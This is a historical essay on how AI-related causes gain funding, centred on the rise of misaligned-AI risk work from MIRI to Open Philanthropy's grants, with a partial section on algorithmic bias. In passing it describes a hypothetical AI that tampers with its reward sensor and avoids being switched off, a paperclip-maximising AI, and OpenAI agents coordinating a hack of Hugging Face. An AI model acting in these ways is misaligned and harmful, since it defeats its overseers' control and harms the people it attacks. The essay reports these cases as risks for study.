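# How AI-related causes move from fringe ideas to funded fields

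## What counts as a funded field, and six factors said to tip a cause

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence propose to spend money and careers on one particular problem, such as biased hiring software or the welfare of AI systems. A problem that people take up in this way is a cause, and causes gain money at very different speeds. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, described in April of that year how a small group could use AI to seize power, and by May 2026 researchers could apply for money to work on the problem through Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*. Work on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, has moved more slowly: it had a research organisation by January 2018, according to a comment under Joey's *How to get a new cause into EA* (2018), but in 2026 the career-advice charity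 80,000 Hours still lists s-risks among its "emerging priorities", apart from the "core problems" where it puts power concentration. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and whose donors fund many AI-related causes.)

### The usual stages

A cause starts on the fringe, where few people work on it, no funder supports it regularly and it has little standing among the relevant experts. A handful of people discuss the problem in private or on a forum until one of them writes the argument down. Somebody begins to work on it full time and wins a first grant, and either a new organisation forms around that person or an existing one takes on the work. Later a funder issues a request for proposals (RFP), an open call for applications on a stated subject. Until then a funder mostly pays people it already knows, and the open call brings in strangers.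 One of the twelve priority areas in Longview's call is field-building, so part of the money goes to increasing the number of people who could apply next time. In the last stage, several funders independently decide to pay for the work.

*Lessons for building up a cause*, a participant's history of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend), groups the same path into four broader stages: producing knowledge, building a community, mobilising projects and resources, and coordinating across the world. By its account, the whole path took more than a decade. The author derived the stages mainly from one successful cause, and they may not always occur in this order.

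In 2026, funding sometimes comes before the organisation instead of after it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), for example, is a call for founders. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the same funder reported approving $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It approved the funding 12 days after the first conversation.

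### Where to draw the line

A funded field is a cause with several organisations, paid full-time staff and repeated grants from more than one source. A single group with a single patron does not qualify, because the cause could disappear when either loses interest. A large one-off prize does not qualify either. The rough threshold between an experiment and a funded field is $10 million in total funding, counted from the first grant. A set of prediction markets on new EA causes uses the same sum.

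A threshold like this is necessary because funders and advocates use the word "field" loosely. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of its funds, Longview wrote that during 2025 it had helped catalyse "emerging fields such as digital sentience". That phrase could describe a dozen laboratories or three people with fellowships. Without a common threshold, historians can also date a cause's success to whichever moment suits their preferred explanation, making it impossible to compare causes.

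The dollar figure is the weakest part of the definition. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, more than $11 million a day. A single open call can reach the marker, as Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* does by offering about $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. The sum also looks small outside AI. Coefficient Giving (2025) described lead poisoning as neglected when philanthropists were spending $10–15 million a year on it. Ten million dollars meant much more to an AI cause in 2015 than it does now, so recent cases have to be judged mainly on the requirement of several organisations and repeated grants.

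Grant totals also leave out the work of company researchers, civil servants and volunteers such as forum moderators. Companies give help in kind, too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for using its model-training service. Even ordinary grants are hard to add up. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and donors, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $400 million, while the funder's own figure for a somewhat different set of programmes is $351 million. The bulletin's compiler could not find out how much more Coefficient Giving gave in unpublished grants.

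### Six tipping factors

People who explain how a fringe cause became a funded field usually credit one or more of six factors: a landmark document, a dedicated organisation, a champion inside a large funder, a hire by a frontier lab, a career-advice listing or a triggering event. Each could work in a different way.

A landmark document is the book, paper or report that becomes the standard statement of a concern. It lets a grantmaker or a professor read the case alone and look for flaws, instead of having to trust someone who already holds the concern. A good argument does not reliably bring money, though. Joey advised anyone proposing a new cause to pick one specific intervention, compare it numerically with the nearest established cause and expect to spend 20 hours or more. A commenter who had already published estimates for drug policy reform, and had written at length on mental health,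 complained that the drug-policy research had drawn little serious interest for the time it took. The commenter thought that new causes become established when the leaders of existing organisations accept them, and that writing is only a means to that end. Joey disagreed in part, replying that the mental-health posts had changed several people's minds, including Joey's.

An organisation gives donors someone to pay. It has a budget and a person answerable for results, and it can outlast its founder's enthusiasm. Another commenter on Joey's post urged the mental-health advocate to start even a nominal project, so that credibility wouldn't rest on one person alone. But an organisation may result from funding as well as attract it. Coefficient Giving sees creating missing organisations as part of its job, and its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation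 led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

A funder champion is someone inside a large funder who has authority over grants and argues for the cause. This is the shortest route from belief to money, because the person who needs persuading controls a budget. The program officer who announced Longview's call in *New RFP on extreme power concentration* thought such concentration might be "one of the most important and neglected problems the world faces". Coefficient Giving's current rules give champions more influence, because a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Identifying a champion doesn't explain who or what convinced them. If a report did, it contributed to success through the champion, and it would be a mistake to count the two as separate causes.

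Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When one of them hires somebody to work on a fringe cause, the cause becomes more credible, because sceptics can see that people who build the systems think the question is worth paying someone to work on. The new employee may also gain access to unreleased models. But the hire can harm a very small field by removing one of the few people in it. Coefficient Giving would now like more people to move out of the labs, and believes that many lab employees could do more good by founding their own projects.

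A career-advice listing supplies a cause with applicants. For causes close to effective altruism, the most important adviser is 80,000 Hours. It publishes profiles of what it considers the world's most pressing problems, runs a job board and a podcast, and gives about 1,400 individual advice calls a year. Early in 2025 it shifted its main focus to AI. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 cites the 2024 EA Survey, in which 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in the movement. That shows a large influence within effective altruism, but it is little evidence about causes that recruit from law schools or civil-rights organisations.

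There is direct evidence that listings bring in staff. For its *Half-year update* on late 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements that it credits to its job board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. But this evidence covers only organisations that were already hiring. 80,000 Hours also warns that the board may under-represent new organisations and problems it knows less well, and a fringe cause would involve both. Listings may therefore speed up existing fields more often than they start new ones.

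Triggering events, such as a scandal or a product launch, draw attention to a cause. Journalists and officials want someone to explain what happened, and people who have already worked on the problem can do so. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research helped to investigate. Coefficient Giving mentions the investigation in describing a recommendation of more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. But Redwood was already an established grantee, and the funder gives other reasons for its faster spending, chiefly rapid progress in AI and the prospect of more donors. Timing alone is weak evidence that an event led to a grant.

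### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest grantmaker in AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune still supplies most of the money. Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, their tractability (what additional money could achieve) and their neglectedness (how little philanthropic money they already attract). The neglectedness criterion gives fringe causes an advantage they would not have with most donors.

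Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises others. According to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, it offers grant recommendations to donors who give over $1 million a year, and it also runs funds of its own. Two smaller funders recur in the history of AI causes. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, takes an interest in AI welfare and in cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives these estimates for AI safety alone, many of them best guesses and some of them counting the same dollar twice:

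| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Older foundations come to AI from their existing work on democracy, labour, education and the arts. In 2025, Ford, MacArthur and eight others jointly committed $500 million over five years, a plan described in MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year among the ten foundations, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

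Governments pay through research councils and through their own offices, whose budgets do not appear in lists of grants. The labs pay mostly in salaries, though OpenAI also has a large philanthropic arm. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promised in March 2026 that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year across medicine, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models.

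These funders may not be fully independent sources. Coefficient Giving gave Longview early operating support, and many of the fortunes behind the grants depend on the value of the same companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of safety money to AI companies' share listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. Two funders can therefore judge a cause independently and still run short of money at the same time.

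### What a history of success can show

To compare causes, a historian has to know four things about each: which factor came first, how long each later step took, who paid, and what the people involved say changed their minds. Dated documents and grant records can settle most of the first three. The fourth rests on testimony from people with a stake in the answer. *Lessons for building up a cause*, for instance, was written by a member of the rationality and effective altruism communities to show that they deserved more credit for the rise of AI alignment.

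Even perfect records of the funded causes would not show why they succeeded. Suppose that 66 causes each have a well-argued founding document and that six of them become funded fields. Someone who studies only those six may conclude that documents bring funding, although a cause with a document had only a one in eleven chance. To judge whether the document helped, we would also need the success rate of causes without one. If they also succeed one time in eleven, the document made no difference, and if they never succeed, it may be necessary. The same comparison is needed for the other factors, including champions and lab hires.

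Comparison cases supply part of what is missing. These are causes that had some of the tipping factors but did not become or remain funded fields. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, included a few stunted fields among the successes, but he chose his cases partly for the quality of the available sources. That preference is hard to avoid, and it favours successful fields because a cause that never had paid staff seldom has anyone left to write its history.

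## Risk from misaligned AI, 2000 to 2017

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The fear is that a powerful misaligned system could resist correction and take resources that people need to live. In 2000 one small institute worked on the problem, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy made it a major priority. This change is unusually well documented because Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, first argued against the institute in public and later explained in writing why he had changed his mind.

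The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. According to a short history by Open Philanthropy, its staff spent several years mainly explaining the risk from misaligned AI to others. They wrote for the public, sought out intellectuals and helped run a conference called the Singularity Summit. They did not turn mainly to technical research until 2013, and most of that research was highly theoretical.

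This cause had a dedicated organisation fourteen years before it had a landmark document, but the organisation alone did not attract much money. MIRI raised about $1.2 million in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked, had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013. Both figures come from *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's 2015 write-up of a brief investigation.

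### Karnofsky's doubts, 2007 to 2012

Karnofsky heard the argument in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. People who later joined the effective altruism movement told him about MIRI and the views of its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He described his reaction nine years later in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He enjoyed the topic and accepted much of the argument. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible to him, he saw no particular reason to assume it would share human values, and he thought the issue deserved more serious attention than it was getting.

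Programmers have to specify a system's goal formally, and the formal goal may differ from the one they had in mind. Karnofsky calls this the value alignment problem. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a factory AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips. The AI does harm by pursuing exactly the goal it has, and it need not misunderstand anyone.

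Karnofsky held back because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. He felt unqualified to judge the argument himself, so he looked at who accepted it. By 2012 he reasoned, roughly, that an important topic usually has credentialed experts, who in this case were presumably computer scientists, and that they weren't supporting MIRI. He thought the easiest explanation was that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage.

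MIRI's conduct made that explanation more plausible to Karnofsky. Its staff seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well before any other group. Many of the supporters he met conceded that MIRI looked weak but argued that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity. Karnofsky rejected arguments of that form, and later acknowledged that MIRI did too.

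In 2011 Karnofsky began to look harder at the issue. He was thinking about how GiveWell might assess projects without a proven record, an effort that later became Open Philanthropy, and donors were asking him about MIRI more often. He also believed he had found the missing counterargument. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, a system that scores possible actions by their estimated consequences and carries out the best one. Karnofsky thought people might instead build tools, which supply information or analysis and leave the action to a human. MIRI's supporters could not convince him that agents were more likely, and friends in technical jobs often found the idea of a tool intuitive.

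He published his full case in 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of MIRI's supporters wrote. It combined the tool argument with the criticism that MIRI lacked impressive endorsements and achievements. By then the cause had an organisation, a community and a body of writing. He had read much of that writing and declined to fund the cause, although he would later control the largest budget in the field.

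### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked on AI. He gathered from them that most of their colleagues took no interest in MIRI's topics, though not necessarily for concrete reasons, and that some avoided the subject for fear of appearing unserious. In January 2014 he and his colleagues began the investigation they published the following year. Over the next few months they interviewed senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University. In June Karnofsky wrote that the field's inactivity might come from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from a failure to act where action could help, and he guessed it was the second.

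That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that once machines match people at most work, AI much more intelligent than people could follow very quickly, and that an extremely powerful agent with the wrong objectives could cause human extinction. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release. He thought it repeated, more clearly and carefully, what MIRI had been arguing without much success, and he expected people in AI to ignore it or pan it.

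He was wrong on both counts. The book attracted much favourable attention, some from public figures. Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Other researchers criticised the book, several in an online discussion at Edge.org, but Karnofsky did not find their objections compelling. Russell complained that many critics had imagined conscious machines with hostile emotions, when the worry was about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective.

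Karnofsky also saw no AI researcher use anything like his distinction between tools and agents, so it was unlikely to be the experts' unstated reason for staying away. His friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so an earlier refutation could not explain why those colleagues had ignored them.

The book changed Karnofsky's mind because other people read it. He had known the argument for seven years and learned little from the text, but he had been interpreting experts' silence about it. Once the book put the argument in front of those experts, he could see whether they had an answer. This differs from the usual account of a landmark document, in which a grantmaker reads it and finds the case convincing.

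Karnofsky's account is a recollection, and he gives no sign of having written down his prediction about the book beforehand. His other views are easier to check, because he published the critique in 2012 and the tentative change of direction in June 2014. By then he already suspected that the experts had no good answer, and he had not yet seen how they received *Superintelligence*, so the book strengthened a change that conversations had begun. He knew the subject well and still misjudged the book's reception, which suggests that forecasting the next funded cause is hard.

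### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Karnofsky and his colleagues paused their investigation when they learned of a coming conference on the same subject. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group in Boston led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, organised it. About 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics met in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Conn (2015) wrote in the institute's review of the year that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, and that by the end essentially everyone had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. Thousands of others signed later.

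The letter committed its signatories to very little. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), Tegmark conceded that the letter was worded only in vague terms, and contrasted it with the principles from a second conference, at Asilomar in 2017. Leading researchers signed those principles too, even though the text referred explicitly to superintelligence and existential risk.

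Karnofsky didn't read the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom either. But he had once guessed that there were strong counterarguments nobody had voiced, and reports from the conference convinced him that he was wrong, because the people most likely to know such arguments were there and none of them had produced one.

In its published investigation, Open Philanthropy made a more doubtful argument about the letter. It did not know whether the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. If they did, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they had signed without engaging with the question, that was also worrying, because the people best placed to examine the risk were not doing so. On this reasoning the signatures could only strengthen the case, so a sceptic could fairly reply that the letter did not test it. The stronger evidence is that the staff looked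 for good counterarguments in interviews, in the debate about the book and at the conference, and found none that persuaded them.

Karnofsky gives several lesser reasons for changing his mind. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, and he now thought agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, produced systems whose workings people could hardly inspect, which weakened his hope that a human could check a tool's reasoning. MIRI had become better organised, and he had come to think more highly of effective altruists in general.

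By early 2015 he had a new explanation for why he hadn't heard from experts on the risk, which was that none existed. He thought the risk mixed technical and social questions, was remote from any recognisable near-term problem and belonged to no particular branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. In March Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority among the global catastrophic risks it studied.

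### Musk's gift and the first grants

Elon Musk attended the Puerto Rico conference and, days after it ended, pledged $10 million to FLI for a research programme. In the announcement, reprinted as Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk pointed to the leading researchers who had signed the letter and said that he agreed with them. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants* (2015), a forum post inviting effective altruists to apply, attributes the gift partly to Bostrom's book. Both accounts could be true if the book persuaded Musk that the problem was real and the letter persuaded him that respectable scientists would work on it. Musk was also already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which noted this when it welcomed the news (CSER, 2015).

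FLI quickly issued a request for proposals. Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of almost $100 million, but Musk's terms capped the first round at $6 million. Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start in case good proposals went unfunded. Its program officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised the funder, and they concluded that the panel would have to turn away promising work. Open Philanthropy therefore contributed $1,186,000, which was enough to fund every proposal that the panel ranked among the strongest, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

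Open Philanthropy's grant also let the panel include shorter projects. Musk required FLI to spend exactly a third of his $6 million in each of three years, but many applicants wanted money for only one or two. With Musk's money alone, the panel would have had to leave out shorter projects to spend the full sum.

On 1 July FLI announced 37 winning projects, which would receive about $7 million. Roughly one applicant in eight succeeded. Three projects studied how an AI could learn what people want by watching their behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received money to make AI systems explain their decisions, and other teams studied human control of weapons and AI's effects on jobs. The winners also included MIRI and the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, which shared £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

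GiveWell valued the competition mainly for its effect on academics, rather than for any single project. It offered the first large sum for AI safety and was the first formal call for mainstream academic work on the subject, and applicants who felt badly treated might not return to the field. The results were mixed. Nearly 300 applications on short notice showed that researchers would take money for this work. But some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because FLI had advised finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the branch of AI that later produced today's most capable systems, was under-represented among the winners.

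Over the next year and a half, the grantees published more than 40 academic papers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017). Whatever they contributed to safety, these ordinary academic papers marked a change in standing for a topic that many researchers had been embarrassed to discuss two years earlier.

### The decision of May 2016

Musk's gift gave Karnofsky a new reason to hesitate. Open Philanthropy looked for neglected causes, and the events that had convinced him this one was important might have convinced others too. If so, it could stop being a good opportunity.

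Three things settled Karnofsky's doubts during 2015. Open Philanthropy staff saw that the FLI competition, with a few million dollars to give, left many good proposals unfunded. Daniel Dewey, a researcher who had worked at FHI and helped run the competition, surveyed the whole field for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky also came to think that very powerful AI could arrive sooner than he had supposed.

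In May 2016, Karnofsky published *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post with the same main title as the earlier investigation. In it, he announced that the cause would be a major priority for the year. He meant mainly that it would get senior staff time, which was scarcer than money because few projects were ready for large grants. He argued for this using Open Philanthropy's three criteria.

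*Importance* means how many people a problem affects and how deeply. Karnofsky assessed it in terms of transformative AI, which he defined as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Even a system that could only do science would count if it did so well enough to speed up the invention of some other world-changing technology. Karnofsky worried about deliberate misuse of such systems and about accidents, including the loss of control that MIRI feared. He gave lower priority to lost jobs because he expected that problem to develop gradually and to attract other people's attention.

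In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave transformative AI a probability of at least 10% within 20 years, by 2036. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. The best available survey of AI researchers supported his estimate, with a typical respondent giving a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2024, but he put little weight on it because he thought the respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, in which they tried to list the remaining obstacles to transformative AI.

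A 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was enough for Open Philanthropy to prioritize AI because it compared causes by multiplying the size of a possible outcome by its probability. Karnofsky thought the stakes were so much higher than those of any issue in American policy that they more than made up for the 90% chance that nothing transformative would happen in that period. Without the 20-year estimate, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's areas, but with a lower priority.

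Karnofsky drew on the new survey of the field to assess *neglectedness*. Many people worked on AI but few worked on its risks, and those few had little contact with mainstream researchers. Open Philanthropy knew of only one other private donor on a similar scale, Musk, and he had turned his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory.

*Tractability* had long been his largest reservation. He had assumed that transformative AI would differ so much from current systems that early technical work would be wasted. The shorter timeline and conversations about research problems that people could start on immediately weakened that objection. He also argued that even if the early results proved useless, the grants would increase the number of people who understood the subject when it became urgent.

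Before committing, Karnofsky and his staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers with whom they had no strong relationship, and spoke with 25. They especially sought critics but met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the subject but seemed broadly supportive. A few prominent people whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample may have underrepresented sceptics. Karnofsky had faced the same difficulty in 2012, since likely opponents may stay silent either because the argument is good or because they are not interested.

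### "Concrete Problems" and the first large grants

On 24 June 2016 Karnofsky added a link to his post to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper by Amodei and colleagues. The paper appeared too late to cause Open Philanthropy's decision, but it mattered because it described the worry about misaligned AI as a set of research problems in the ordinary terms of machine learning. Until then, a machine-learning researcher who had read *Superintelligence* and agreed with it had no obvious experiment to run.

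Karnofsky's May post gives an example of such a problem. DeepMind had trained a reinforcement learning system to play Atari games, with the game score as its reward. Inside a video game, the system can raise the score only by playing well. A more capable system, free to act in the world, could instead alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always shows the maximum, then avoid being switched off. Formally, this would be a correct solution to the problem the programmers set. The behavior might appear only once the system was sophisticated enough to carry it out, so earlier tests would not reveal it. The research task is to design a system that pursues the real goal even though it can observe that goal only indirectly and the measured reward is open to tampering.

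A doctoral student or company researcher could study small versions of problems like this in existing systems and publish the results, without having to defend a prediction about superintelligence to colleagues. Karnofsky thought it would be difficult to build a community of researchers without concrete technical challenges for them to work on. MIRI's research agenda had not met that need. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risk and was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

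No one knows how many people the paper brought into the field. The later forum post *How did the AI safety talent pipeline come to work so well* lists it with *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays as the conceptual groundwork on which people began to build careers from about 2016, but that is a judgement made in hindsight. The paper was also not independent of the funder, since its lead author had reviewed the 2015 applications and helped to form Karnofsky's view of when transformative AI might arrive.

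Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* then recommended a large grant to launch an academic centre under Russell, whose public agreement had impressed Karnofsky two years before. Despite its advisers' doubts, Open Philanthropy also made a small first grant to MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)* gives the reasons, among them that MIRI had articulated the value alignment problem early and that its research might improve. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* describes a much larger renewal in October 2017.

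| Year | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million pledged |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years |

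Karnofsky reports in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that Open Philanthropy's AI grants for 2017 came to about $40 million. Three-quarters of that went to OpenAI. MIRI and two university groups, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford, shared $6.5 million for technical safety research.

A contemporary estimate was much lower. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million, a figure repeated in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Open Philanthropy's figure covered the grants it recommended that year, including some money that recipients would spend over several years and a grant to a company that also built AI. The lower figure probably gives a better idea of how much safety work went on in 2017. By either figure, the cause had become a funded field by the end of that year.

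### Luck or groundwork

The participant who divided the history of alignment into four stages thinks *Superintelligence* succeeded because the rationality and effective altruism communities had spent years preparing for an opportunity like this. That participant rejects the popular account that AI safety was lucky, in which an academic's book sold by chance, a few celebrities happened to read it, and one of them had $10 million to give.

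The personal connections support the claim about preparation. Yudkowsky's essays built LessWrong's readership, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs courses in clear thinking, grew out of that readership. Four of FLI's five founders had taken part in the center's programmes, and Tegmark called the center instrumental in the institute's creation. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to MIRI, helped found both FLI and the Cambridge centre that Musk advised. Karnofsky heard the argument from members of the same circle and met his three technical advisers through GiveWell and effective altruism. So when the book attracted attention, people who had known one another for years were ready to hold a conference, run a grant competition and judge the applications.

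The groundwork cannot explain the timing, however. MIRI had made much the same argument since the early 2000s and had a devoted community for much of that time, yet Karnofsky was still unconvinced in 2012. AI itself changed around 2014. Google had bought DeepMind for a reported $500 million, other technology companies were opening laboratories, and attendance at the main machine-learning conference was growing fast. Researchers and donors had a new reason to wonder where the work was leading. Neither MIRI nor FHI had brought about this growth, and if the same book had been published ten years earlier, it might well have had the reception Karnofsky predicted.

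A less flattering reading of the connections is that friends persuaded Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had come from FHI. MIRI's former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then an analyst at GiveWell, and his successor lived with two other GiveWell analysts. Karnofsky judged the change in his social circle a relatively minor factor. He also listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations in 2016. But he had known members of the community since 2007 and resisted their argument for most of the next seven years, and the evidence he says moved him came largely from outsiders such as Russell. Still, friends interpreted much of that evidence for him, including the reports of what ordinary AI researchers thought.

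The groundwork looks more important in the years after the book. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey in which 329 respondents named the people and institutions that had influenced them most. A quarter listed a university group among their top four influences and a fifth listed 80,000 Hours, while 11% named Yudkowsky's writing and 4% Bostrom's. The answers suggest that the book had a small direct effect on recruits compared with organisations that a wider community had built and funders later paid for. They provide little evidence about how funders made their decisions in 2015.

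Most plausibly, luck (a boom in deep learning and a billionaire's interest) explains much of the timing, while years of preparation explain how quickly attention turned into grants and who received them. Preparation may have been necessary, but one success cannot establish that, and fourteen years of modest budgets are good evidence that it was not enough on its own.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

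In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations, roughly 600 of them on technical research and the rest on policy, advocacy and other work. The same counting method gave about 400 in 2022. The method misses many university researchers and Chinese groups, so the true number is probably higher.

Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and expects to commit about six times as much in 2026. The November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists thirteen funders, whose estimated giving totals roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, including some double counting. Its 2026 figure for Longview ($200 million) is lower than the one in the previous section's table, and its figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($64 million) is higher.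 The totals exclude the budgets of the government institutes created from 2023 onwards.

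## Algorithmic bias and discrimination

Algorithmic bias is a tendency of software to treat one group worse than another, for instance by overstating the risk that Black defendants will reoffend or misreading the faces of dark-skinned women. The people who turned it into a cause came mostly from civil-rights organisations, newsrooms, law schools and computer science departments, and older foundations such as Ford paid for much of the work. Critics of algorithmic bias could count the mistakes of systems already in use and sometimes name the people harmed, whereas MIRI had to argue about machines that nobody had built.

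### Civil-rights groups and the first grants

The Ford Foundation became involved well before the famous studies. *Lessons from the Table*, its retrospective account, dates the foundation's concern to 2010. Part of the concern was that marginalised communities lacked internet access, but the account also mentions unaccountable automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit and criminal justice.

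In 2011 David Robinson and Harlan Yu founded a consulting firm, now called Upturn, that advised nonprofits and foundations on technology policy. The Ford Foundation gave the firm $338,000 in July 2013, partly to help a group of civil-rights organisations with privacy and data questions, and another $480,000 in September 2014. Two months later the foundation gave $100,000 to Data & Society, a research institute, to bring civil-rights leaders and technologists together. The three grants total $918,000, less than a tenth of the rough marker for a funded field.

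In February 2014 a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP published a set of civil-rights principles for big data. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), national civil-rights organisations had never before spoken publicly about what privacy and big data meant for the communities they represent. Robinson and Yu were the coalition's technical advisers, and their first Ford grant paid for their work during this period.

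The White House was then conducting a 90-day review of big data. Its report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended them to, and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. That December, NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, whose abstract presents it as a response to this call. So the computer scientists organised after the civil-rights groups and the government had taken up the subject.

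Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who blogs as mathbabe, described the workshop in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else working on them. At the workshop, she heard Michael Tschantz present experiments that he and Anupam Datta had run on Google's advertising. They created fake users who had no browsing history and differed only in their stated sex. The users listed as men saw far more advertisements promising jobs that paid over $200,000. The advertisements were actually for career coaching, and the advertisers might have chosen to target men. O'Neil also wondered whether the result would hold an hour later, since Google constantly changes its system.

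Robinson and Yu spoke about their work with policymakers, and the discussion turned to persuasion. The participants decided they needed examples to counter the hand-picked ones they saw in congressional hearings, preferably stories of innocent people wronged by an algorithm. O'Neil reported that they were looking for such stories.

### "Machine Bias"

In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article examining COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sold to courts to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The article showed a photograph of Bernard Parker, a Black man rated high risk, beside one of Dylan Fugett, a white man rated low risk.

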